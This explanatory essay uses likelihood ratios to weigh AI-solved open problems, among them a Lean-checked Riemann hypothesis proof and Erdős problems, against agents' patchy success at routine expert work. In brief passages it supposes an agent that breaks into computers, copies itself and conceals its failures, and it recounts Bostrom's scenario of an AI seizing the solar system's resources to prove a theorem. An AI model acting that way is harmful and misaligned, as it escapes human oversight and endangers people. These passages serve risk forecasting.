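# Solved Open Problems and Routine Expert Work as Evidence of General AI Capability

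## The question and how evidence bears on it

People who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) can look at which problems AI systems have solved that no person had, and at how often the systems complete ordinary professional work competently. In November 2026 these two records looked very different. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which develop the proof-checking language Lean, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The same week, the rival company OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) how well its coding agents (AI models that can run programs and act on the results) handled tasks from its own researchers. In October, the agents finished without human help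 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

The 46% is an estimate that depends on what the researchers chose to delegate, and the other 54% may include many tasks that an agent finished after a little help. Still, the proof and the 46% point in different directions, and a forecaster has to decide which should count for more. A forecaster could take the proof as a sign that little intellectual work remains out of AI's reach, and the 46% as a practical problem that engineers will solve. Another could take the 46% as the better guide to how AI will affect the world, and the proof as a spectacular result from a field that happens to suit machines.

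### Two kinds of evidence, three things to forecast

A *frontier open problem* is a well-known question that experts have tried and failed to answer, such as a famous mathematical conjecture. A *routine expert workflow* is a multi-step job that a competent professional completes regularly, with tools, incomplete instructions and consequences for error. Examples include closing a company's monthly accounts and finding out why a piece of software has slowed down. An open problem is hard because nobody knows the answer. Thousands of people can close monthly accounts, but the job is still hard because they have to complete dozens of small steps, several of them badly specified, without missing any.

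Forecasters also differ in what they want to predict. *General capability* is ability that carries over to many kinds of task, including ones a system was not trained or selected for. *Transformative AI* is AI that changes society or economic growth on a scale comparable to the industrial revolution. *Risk-relevant autonomy* is the ability to pursue a goal through many steps in the real world without human help, to a degree that could cause serious harm.

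It is tempting to treat these as one thing at three levels of alarm, but they can come apart. Imagine a system that could do any desk job but cost more per hour than the people it would replace, or one whose every decision the law required a human to sign. Its general capability would be high and its effect on growth small. A system that was good at little besides designing drugs, on the other hand, might change the economy a great deal. And dangerous autonomy does not require all-round competence. An agent that could break into computers, copy itself and pay its own bills might do serious harm while being hopeless at a tax return. It could even fail at most of what it tried, provided that the failures did not give it away. (Whether it would try at all is a question of *propensity*, what a system tends to do when it has the choice, and neither a proof nor a set of accounts reveals much about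 that.)

So "how much does the proof count?" has no answer until someone says what it is supposed to count towards.

### The likelihood ratio

Probability theory has a standard way to express how strongly an observation supports a hypothesis. Write the forecaster's belief as odds: a probability of 20% is one chance for against four against, or 0.25. Then

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(evidence if the hypothesis is false)

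The prior and posterior odds are the odds before and after the observation. The fraction made by the two probabilities is the *likelihood ratio*. A ratio of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, a higher ratio raises it, and a lower ratio lowers it. Usefully, the method needs no unit of capability. When a system proves a theorem, a forecaster has to estimate only how likely the proof would be in each of two worlds, not how many points smarter the system became.

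In an invented example, a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that today's AI systems could do most of the work of a competent professional in most desk jobs. The forecaster then learns that an AI system has solved a famous open problem. How much this should change the probability depends heavily on the details.

| P(solution if the hypothesis is true) | P(solution if it is false) | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
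|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 6 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 30 | 88% |

In the row with 0.6, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 and the new odds are 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, which is a probability of 0.375 ÷ 1.375, or about 27%. With 0.15 in place of 0.6, the new odds are 1.5 and the probability is 60%. So two people could end up more than thirty percentage points apart even if they saw the same proof, started from the same prior and agreed that a broadly capable system would probably have found it.

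The result in the example depends mostly on the second column, the probability of the feat without the wider ability. Raising the first column from 0.9 to 1.0 would move the 60% only to about 63%. Someone who thinks the second probability is high can point out that mathematical results can be checked exactly, that mathematics has an enormous written literature, and that a company can devote a lot of money and expert attention to a single famous problem. Someone who thinks it is low can answer that there was no solution to copy, and that a long proof takes many of the same skills as other long work, such as keeping track of a plan and recognizing and backing out of dead ends. Both are making claims about how abilities are related in AI systems, and being more impressed by the theorem won't show who is right.

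A solved conjecture is no evidence of wider ability only if the two probabilities in the table are equal, which is a strong claim. Most sceptics need only claim that the ratio between them is not much above one.

The second probability is hard to estimate in hindsight, because once a proof exists, it is easy to explain why a narrow system was always going to find it. A forecaster can guard against this by writing down the probability before the event and describing the event honestly. "An AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis" is less probable in advance than "an AI system proved some famous conjecture", because many different results would satisfy the looser description.

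The same formula applies to failures, but the disagreement is then over how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Suppose the forecaster who has reached 60% now learns that agents finish fewer than half of the half-day tasks people give them. Such failures would be expected if the hypothesis were false, with a probability of, say, 0.8. A forecaster who gives them a probability of 0.1 if the hypothesis is true falls from 60% to 16%, while one who gives them 0.6 falls only to 53%.

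There are decent reasons to say 0.6. An agent may fail because nobody gave it the right password or told it what everyone in the office knows. It may also fail because of its *harness*, the surrounding program that runs its tools, stores its notes and restarts it after an error. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that work through long tasks, reports a recurring finding that the harness, rather than the model, often limits how long a task an agent can complete. In that case, a failed workflow is weaker evidence about the model than it seems. It is still good evidence about how well the system would work for an employer today, but that is a different hypothesis and needs its own pair of probabilities.

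This forecaster moved from 20% to 60% and then down again by multiplying the odds by one likelihood ratio for the proof and another for the failures. This is valid only if the two observations are independent of each other, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. They probably are not, because the same training method may explain both the proof and the failures.

### Tasks with a check and tasks without one

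The method is reinforcement learning on *verifiable tasks*, whose results someone can check quickly and reliably, often with a program. *Judgement tasks*, such as choosing a research direction, have no quick, clear test of quality.

AI companies first train a language model to predict text, then train it further by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem many times. A program scores each attempt by running the code against tests, comparing the final number with the known answer, or passing the proof to a checker such as Lean. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make what it did in high-scoring attempts more likely next time. After many problems, the model is much better at the kind of problem that a program can score.

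A formal proof is close to the ideal case for training because it can be checked quickly and reliably. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines long, far more than anyone could read in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities ran it through several independent checkers within about a day. The choice of a research direction is much harder to score. Feedback may take a year and is ambiguous when it comes, since a good idea can fail through bad luck and the researcher never sees what the alternatives would have produced. A training procedure that needs thousands of scored attempts therefore gets very little usable data. A company could have people or another model grade the choices, but the system would then learn to produce what graders like, which may differ from what works.

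Long tasks are harder to evaluate even when the result can be checked. If an agent takes four hundred actions and the tests fail at the end, the failure does not show which actions were wrong. Chen and colleagues found in every part of the literature they surveyed that a single final verdict becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers respond by trying to score the intermediate steps.

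This is why abilities can be uneven. A person who can prove deep theorems in number theory can almost certainly run an ordinary week-long project, because human abilities tend to go together and people develop both in the course of one life. The inference is shakier for a model trained most heavily on tasks that are easy to score, though it may still hold. Breaking a question into parts and noticing one's own mistakes are useful in accounting as well as number theory, and a model that learns these habits on checkable problems may carry them over to other work. How far it does so is an empirical question. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added more open-ended tasks to the tests that the nonprofit METR gives to AI models. At the time, MIT Technology Review called this carry-over the central question, according to Newsroom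 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Both open problems and routine work include some tasks with verifiable results and others that rest on judgement. Fixing a bug that a test suite can detect is routine and verifiable. Advising a client whether to settle a lawsuit is routine for a lawyer, but no test can verify the advice. Historians have argued for centuries about why Rome fell, and no program can verify an answer to that open problem either. A solved conjecture and a botched office job therefore often differ both in whether anyone had done the task before and in whether anyone can verify the result. If AI systems do well on the conjecture and badly on the job, the difference in verifiability may explain more of the gap than the difference in novelty.

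Research on agents overlooks much of the work professionals do every day. Chen and colleagues define a task as a desired end state "together with a checkable completion criterion". This definition suits a survey of experiments, which need some way to tell success from failure, but it excludes professional work that has no such criterion.

### Peak and typical performance

*Peak performance* is the best result a system can reach with large resources, such as many attempts, long running times and expert guidance. *Typical performance* is the result of an ordinary attempt. The gap between them matters much less when answers can be checked reliably. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each try. Over 3,000 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. If a program can identify a correct answer, the failed attempts waste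 only computing time. Without such a program, the user has to pick one of the 3,000 answers blindly, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right.

In long workflows, by contrast, small error rates compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake completes a hundred-step job only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Real agents do catch some of their mistakes, so the figure is too low as a prediction, but it shows how a system can be reliable at each step and still be likely to fail at the whole job. Chen and colleagues call this difference between single-step and whole-job reliability the "horizon gap" and argue that it is the main obstacle to lasting use of agents in the real world.

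Even on very easy questions, a model that succeeds once may not succeed every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find simple, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. It grouped the questions into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They scored 100% when one success within a family was enough, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed every time, across repeated tries and variants. Much of the drop from the single-try score is due to compounding, since four independent answers at 97% each would all be right about 89% of the time. The questions were also chosen so that a failure would be surprising, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the results are a poor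 guide to how often a model would make a mistake in, say, a legal memo. But the same models can score 100%, 97% or 86% on a single test, depending on whether it measures their peak, their typical attempt or their *reliability*, meaning consistency across repeated attempts and small variations of a task.

Solved open problems also differ in how far they are from typical performance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report in which the science writer Konstantin Kakaes contrasted Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. The Riemann proof is about as pure a case of peak performance as one could find. A result from one prompt looks much more like an ordinary attempt, but 377 is a count of successes, and calculating a success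 rate would require the number of problems tried.

Whether a forecaster should look at peak or typical performance depends on the forecast. A discovery or a catastrophic break-in needs to happen only once, so peak performance is informative about both. A firm that wants to let an AI system do its accounts unchecked cares about the system's performance in a typical month, and even more about its performance in the worst month.

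## How AI systems came to solve famous open problems

In autumn 2025, AI systems were mostly helping mathematicians find old papers that contained forgotten solutions to minor problems. By November 2026, they had helped settle some of the best-known questions in mathematics. The stages of the work stayed much the same. Someone chose a problem, a model produced ideas and tried many of them, people or programs checked the result, and mathematicians tried to understand it. Models took over the middle stages much faster than the first and last.

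### Choosing the problem

Many of the early problems came from one list. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand questions scattered across his papers and letters. In 2023 the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website, and where Erdős had been vague, Bloom worked out the most sensible version of the question. AI companies later realised that the list could serve as a benchmark, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. The list suited language models because most of the problems belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which the models handled better than other areas. The problems also range from curiosities to central questions, so even a weak system might solve some.

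The earliest successes came from searching the literature. In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, asked ChatGPT about Erdős Problem 339, which looked too easy to still be open. ChatGPT pointed to a paper that had already solved it. *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026) reports that Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then found overlooked solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. By February 2026 AI tools had helped get about 100 problems marked as solved, mostly by finding existing solutions. Google's Gemini found one in a passing remark in a 1981 paper that did not connect it with Erdős.

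People could easily mistake an old solution for a new one. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with his friend Liam Price, posted a proof of Problem 333. Barreto believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own before any human. Within hours another user of Bloom's site pointed out that Erdős had published a resolution in 1977. By January 4 Barreto and Price had solved Problem 728, on when certain numbers are divisible by others, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, a general-purpose model open to paying customers. Nobody could find an earlier solution to that problem.

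Choosing a problem can also mean choosing which version of it to attack, and a dispute in September 2026 was about how much that choice matters. An unreleased OpenAI model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down: a flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity in a finite time. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each, and its official statement allows a proof of breakdown in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's model took that route, as Levent Alpöge and a collaborator had privately done. The collaborator wrote that almost nobody else was working on the forced version, and that a model given only the problem statement would not arrive at it within days. If that is right, the model's instructions contained an important part of the solution, though the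 model still had to develop a promising direction into a complete proof.

### Producing ideas and searching through them

In October 2025, Ernest Ryu, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, used ChatGPT to work on a question from 1983 about a method for finding the lowest point of a function. The method takes larger steps downhill if its earlier steps were large, and nobody had proved that it always settles down instead of overshooting back and forth for ever. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs, but the steps before the error were often correct and sometimes useful. Ryu did most of the search by hand, picking out those steps and putting them into the next prompt. Solving a simplified version of the problem took about 12 hours over three days, and the full one took a few more days, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*.

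This was possible because Ryu could recognise a correct step. Price says he cannot verify the solutions he gets, so he gave each one to a fresh copy of the chatbot, asked it to look for mistakes, and repeated the process until the solution looked workable. He and Barreto also found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told a problem was unsolved, so they wrote prompts that made the problem seem easier than it was.

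Companies have automated the same loop. In August 2026 Jarred Sumner asked Claude to try to solve the Riemann hypothesis. One Claude session directed many others, some of which served as "referees" for the others' arguments; Anthropic noted that none of these referees were people. The run did not settle the hypothesis, but it produced a new theorem about the Riemann zeta function, which the hypothesis concerns. Claude offered to write up the theorem and recommended that a human number theorist check it. The paper, Claude (2026), lists the model as author, credits Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation, and names two Anthropic mathematicians as responsible for communicating the result. In *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, Scientific American judged at the time that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution.

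A different kind of search works when a program can score each attempt. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system built around Gemini, writes short programs that construct mathematical objects, keeps the programs whose objects score best, and produces variations on them. Four mathematicians tried it on 67 problems in 2025. It slightly improved the best known result on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. An expert could probably have found any one of the improvements in a few months, but the team got comparable results in a day or two each, often outside their own fields.

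The earlier results do not show that a model can have a surprising idea. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced a counterexample to the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which made it hard for sceptics to maintain that models only combined standard methods on problems that few people had tried. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the number could grow only very slightly faster than *n*, and most mathematicians believed him. An unreleased model that OpenAI was evaluating built arrangements with more such pairs than the conjecture allows. It used algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Tim Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation".

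By October, a single run of one model could do much of what Ryu and Price had done by hand. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimated the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result and noted that this amount of computing ruled out the swarms of 10,000 agents used in earlier work.

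### How often the attempts succeed

For the October release, OpenAI also published the number of problems it had tried, about 4,000. The 372 problems with results are 9.3% of that total. Of these, OpenAI counted 63% as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, so by its count about 6% of the problems it tried were fully solved.

| Run | Problems tried | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind with Gemini, January 2026 | about 700 | 4 solved, 9 old solutions found |
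| First Proof, February 2026 | 10 | more than half solved, counting all entrants |
| Google DeepMind agent, May 2026 | 353 | 9 solved |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | about 4,000 | 372 with results, about 235 of them full solutions |

The rates for the three company runs rise from 0.6% to 2.5% to 9.3%, but this is a poor measure of progress because the runs used different problems. Both DeepMind runs drew on Bloom's list, and the May run used only the problems on it that had already been stated in formal logic. OpenAI assembled its own 4,000 problems and did not limit them to Erdős problems. OpenAI had also announced ten results on August 1, but the only figure for how many problems it tried is a rumour of about 500, repeated in a social media post by theHigherGeometer (2026).

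Including the failures also raises the cost per solution. In May, DeepMind reported a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If that is an average over all 353 problems, each of the nine solutions cost about 39 times as much, or roughly $10,000. If OpenAI's failures in October cost as much on average as its successes, each result cost about eleven times the estimate by Leech and colleagues, or roughly $1,000 to $11,000. These sums are still small compared with a mathematician's salary for a year of work on one problem.

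For First Proof, eleven leading mathematicians took ten problems from their own research that they had solved but not published, and gave anyone with an AI system one week to find proofs. The problems and the deadline were public so that no one could pick out the successes afterwards. The organisers had also tried the problems on language models to check that no answers were in the training data. Even so, someone soon found a partial proof of one problem in an archived copy of the website of Martin Hairer, who had set it.

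There were so many entries that checking them became the hard part. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, said that a model will produce something that looks like a solution about 90% of the time and sound confident about it. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto looked at many of the early entries and found most of them bogus. The models eventually solved more than half of the problems, with varying amounts of human help. This total combines the results of many systems and users, so it is closer to peak than to typical performance. The problems were also easier than famous conjectures in that their authors knew each had a proof short enough to be one piece of a research paper. An open conjecture may be false, or may need theory that nobody has developed.

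### Checking a proof in Lean

Some results are easy to check whatever produced them. The Jacobian conjecture, posed by Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939, is about maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point. The conjecture implies that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never sends two different points to the same place. On July 19, 2026, Alpöge posted a counterexample found with Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude Fable 5. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to the same place. Anyone with algebra software can check this by differentiating the formulas and substituting the three points. People chose the problem, which Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested to Alpöge,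 and ran the model. Mathew told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, that the answer was clearly correct but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story" about why.

There is no such shortcut for checking a long proof. For the unit distance result, OpenAI turned to nine prominent mathematicians, who read the proof and commented on it in a companion paper. Human referees cannot do this for hundreds of papers in a week, and they are likely to miss some errors when a model fills gaps in its work with plausible text.

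Lean deals with both problems. The author of a Lean proof, human or model, writes every definition and logical step as code. A small program called the *kernel* then checks that each step follows from the axioms and what came before. This check works the same way however long the proof is, however strange its ideas are, and whether or not anyone understands it. An author can leave a gap only by marking it with the keyword "sorry", which anyone can search for.

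But the kernel cannot check whether a theorem in Lean means what its English title suggests. If the code defined "prime number" wrongly, the kernel would accept a valid proof about the wrong objects. Eight days before Alpöge's Riemann proof, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask of any AI-generated Lean proof, which Torres summarises. Does the theorem in Lean mean the same as the theorem in ordinary language? Does the code compile without errors? Is the theorem it proves the one announced? Does the proof pass the kernel's check only because of a bug?

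A successful check also covers only the Lean version of a proof. The Navier–Stokes result came with both a written proof and a Lean proof, and Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the two do not correspond. A model translating an argument into Lean may find a gap and work around it. The theorem is then proved, but the written argument could still be wrong.

OpenAI's October results were checked unevenly. According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which is not unusual in research mathematics. One of the most striking papers, on whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, depended on two other unconfirmed papers from the same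 release. A theorem about the Riemann zeta function was much better supported. Its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses the existing definition of the function in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, so a reader can inspect it in minutes.

Machine checking had become more common for major results by November. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem, both with Lean versions, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The theorem is about the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers with formulas that differ only in some plus and minus signs. The determinant takes relatively few additions and multiplications even for a large table, and the new proofs establish that there is no comparably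 efficient method for the permanent.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. Mathematicians already knew that all the zeros, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie in a vertical strip where the real part (the horizontal coordinate) is between 0 and 1. Riemann conjectured that they all lie on the centre line, where the real part is ½. Until October 2026, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in thin regions along the strip's edges, which narrow with height. OpenAI's release of October 6 contained a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. OpenAI noted that this result did not come from its standard procedure, so the three-hour average does not apply to it.

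Alpöge's timeline begins on the same day. In one of the arguments that OpenAI released, Alpöge recognised a version of a method that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov had invented for a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Stepanov's method counts the solutions of an equation by constructing a polynomial that is zero at each one. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, so the equation has at most 1,000 solutions. If each solution is a zero repeated ten times (a *multiplicity* of ten), the limit falls to 100 solutions. The method's strength comes from high multiplicity, but OpenAI's argument had a multiplicity of only one.

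Raising the multiplicity of a polynomial's zero means making the polynomial's derivatives vanish there too. Whole numbers have no obvious derivatives, so nobody had been able to carry the method over to the original problem. By October 9 Alpöge and Claude were calculating with derivatives on a special kind of elliptic curve. By about October 19 they were working with what Alpöge calls a toy setting, a simpler version of the problem in which they could combine two quite different ideas. One of these ideas had already led to a surprisingly simple proof of a famous theorem. On October 20 they chose a particular weighted sum over the primes as the quantity to control.

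Alpöge reports steering the work towards a situation in the real problem that resembled the toy setting, from which Claude moved ahead. Alpöge singles out Claude's suggestion to replace multiplicity with *theta lifts*, which turn one highly symmetric function into another with a different group of symmetries. Each lift in a chain substitutes for one extra degree of multiplicity. Claude proposed a chain whose length is the square root of the length of the prime sum, or about a thousand lifts for a sum over the numbers up to a million. This part of the argument uses areas of number theory in which Alpöge admits to having little mastery. The timeline ends on November 16, when the proof also covered the *generalized Riemann hypothesis* for a related family of functions.

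*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide to the Lean code, divides the argument into three parts and places nearly all the difficulty in the first. There, the chains of theta lifts give an upper limit on certain weighted sums over the primes. Over long ranges of *x*, the sums never exceed their expected value by much more than the square root of *x*. The second part uses this limit to exclude zeros to the right of the centre line. A zero with real part 0.6, for instance, would make the sums swing above and below their expected value by about *x*^0.6, which breaks the limit once *x* is large. In the short third part, the zeros' symmetry about the centre line means that excluding them on the right also excludes them on the left.

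The account of who contributed what comes mainly from one participant. Claude compiled the timeline, and Alpöge warned that the descriptions of the parts where Claude was the expert paraphrase its summaries and might make no sense. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that Anthropic had not released the model, so outsiders could not repeat the process with a less expert guide. It is therefore hard to say how far Claude would have got without someone who had prepared for this problem since his student days. The failed run in August began with a direct request to attack the hypothesis, which suggests that guidance mattered. But this evidence is weak, because OpenAI had not yet published the argument that gave Alpöge his starting point, and the model may have been different.

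The proof can be checked without relying on anyone's account. On November 20 Alpöge released 175,187 Lean files, and within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities had answered all four of Buzzard's questions. The formal statement was already part of Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that the final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, which ruled out a changed definition of the zeta function. To answer the last question, the communities exported the proof as plain data, so that any malicious code in the files couldn't interfere, and ran it through several checkers written by different programmers in different languages. Two of these checkers have been formally proven never to accept an invalid proof.

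Others also checked the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, searched every file for hidden assumptions and found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independently written kernel then checked all 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results the theorems rely on. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, recorded that some slower checks were still running on November 22 but that none had rejected the proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who ran many of the checks, put the chance that anything was wrong at "approximately zero".

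### Explaining the proof to people

Alpöge and Claude also produced a written version of more than 250,000 pages. Its first theorem began by observing that a number other than ½ is either greater or less than ½. Alpöge judged the written version unreadable and released only the Lean code, which contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. The machine had produced a proof and verified that it was correct, but no one, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end.

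Earlier results had been much easier to understand and build on. The nine mathematicians who examined the unit distance counterexample wrote a streamlined version of it, and others substantially improved the result within weeks. Bloom and three colleagues used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. In a project that Ravi Vakil of Stanford University and two other mathematicians described in January 2026, a system based on Gemini proved a simple case so clearly that the mathematicians saw how the general argument should go. They sketched it, and the system filled in the details. Vakil could not say whether the key idea came from the people or the model.

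Terence Tao, a Fields Medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared three AI-assisted results announced on November 20 by how "digested" they were, according to Torres. People could read the proof about the equations of frictionless fluids and the new argument about Navier–Stokes without an outside force, although the Navier–Stokes argument was incomplete. The Riemann proof existed only in Lean.

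People and models began shortening the proof at once. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original's length. It passed Rubinstein's checks the next day. An account in ordinary mathematical language is taking longer. Rubinstein used Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's Codex to write a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory, but the November 22 draft reduces the hypothesis to 13 other statements and proves none of them outright.

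Mathematicians disagree about whether Alpöge should have released the proof. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to publish a proof that its author did not fully understand. The number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, replied that the alternative was to throw a correct proof away. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), he argued that Conrad's standard comes from a time when a proof could not exist unless its author understood it. Calegari thought Alpöge was perhaps better than anyone else at getting new theorems out of AI, but could not tell how much of the success came from that skill and how much from better models and more computing power. He first compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book containing the proof on a shelf. After a reader objected, he agreed that the comparison made Alpöge sound too passive, and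 said he did not know how to judge the achievement.

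## What a solved open problem shows about other abilities

Shortly after Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of AI safety, argued on social media that it was a warning about much more than mathematics. Yudkowsky called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared the news to a private company producing a million tons of 15% enriched uranium. That uranium is not weapons-grade, but the same production line may be able to go further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces the argument, which depends on five premises:

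- People had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a sign of dangerous AI, so nobody picked the sign to fit the event.
- An AI system did enough of the work for the proof to reflect its abilities.
- The methods behind the proof can "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test".
- Building better AI is something that people can definitely test.
- AI that is very good at building AI would soon become dangerous.

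Some people accept everything except the conclusion about danger. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agrees that models will soon make similar leaps in AI research, but thinks it is lucky that superhuman research ability arrived before broad real-world autonomy, because people may be able to use that ability to make AI safer. The other four premises concern what the proof shows about ability.

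### What naming the problem in advance repairs

A solved problem is weaker evidence of broad capability when forecasters choose it after the fact, because they can nearly always find one. Suppose there are 20 famous open problems. A system that is good at mathematics and little else has a 10% chance of solving each of them within a year, and a broadly capable system has a 50% chance. If the chances are independent, even the narrow system has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of solving at least one, and the broad system almost certainly will. A solution to at least one famous problem therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, which moves a forecaster from 20% to 22% confidence that the system is broadly capable. If the forecaster had named one problem beforehand and the system solved it, the ratio would be 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5, and the forecaster would move from 20% to 56%. Yudkowsky makes the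 same point when he says that, after earlier results, people could reasonably ask whether AI was just solving the famous problems that happened to be easy for it.

People did name an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign in advance, but less of this is on record than Yudkowsky's mention of three decades suggests. In 2024 Andrew Sutherland, who later helped check the proof, said that an AI able to prove the hypothesis was "not one I'd want to meet", as Häggström recalls. Snider links to an earlier post in which Yudkowsky called proving it a dangerous threshold. Older mentions tend to warn about giving a powerful AI a hard goal, not about the ability to prove the theorem. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Kai Williams, 2026) describes a scenario from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI told to prove the hypothesis turns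 the solar system into computing hardware. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* tentatively traces the idea to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

Häggström also remembered a 2019 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander as an example, but found on checking that it was about P versus NP. If forecasters would have accepted either problem as the sign, the ratio in the example drops from 5 to about 4 (0.75 ÷ 0.19). A fixed list, such as the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000, avoids this difficulty because it also includes the problems that AI has not solved. People settled one of the seven, the Poincaré conjecture, in the early 2000s, and AI systems with varying amounts of human help settled two more between September and November 2026.

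A sign chosen in advance can still be unreliable. The forecaster in the example still had to base the 10% and the 50% on a theory about which abilities go together. Famous problems also attract effort from companies, which gives even a narrow system a better chance of solving them. In 2024, for example, an OpenAI employee was publicly suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis. Finally, Sutherland was talking about an AI that could prove the hypothesis, but in November an AI and a specialist proved it together.

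Another objection is that if AI solved the problem sooner than expected, the problem must have been easier than expected. Häggström reports that Nate Soares, who has long worked with Yudkowsky, conceded this but replied that radically more efficient AI algorithms may also be "easier than expected." This is a good reason for forecasters to be less confident that such algorithms are far away. But it is weak evidence that they are close, because one problem turning out to be easier than it looked doesn't mean the next one will.

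### Counting the attempts

A company that announces 20 solved problems may have solved 2% of 1,000 or 40% of 50. A forecaster should expect a 2% chance of success on the next problem from the same source in the first case and 40% in the second. OpenAI's results vary about as widely. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% success rate of its October release with a 45% rate in an earlier announcement. The rate depends on the list of problems as well as the model, so the difference need not mean that the model got worse, and a company can raise its rate by trying fewer and easier problems.

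Unreported failures are less misleading in mathematics than in medicine. If researchers test 1,000 useless drugs, some will look effective by chance, but a model that tries 1,000 conjectures will not prove a false one by chance if Lean checks the proofs. Unreported failures therefore affect only what a forecaster can infer about the next task, not whether the published proofs are correct.

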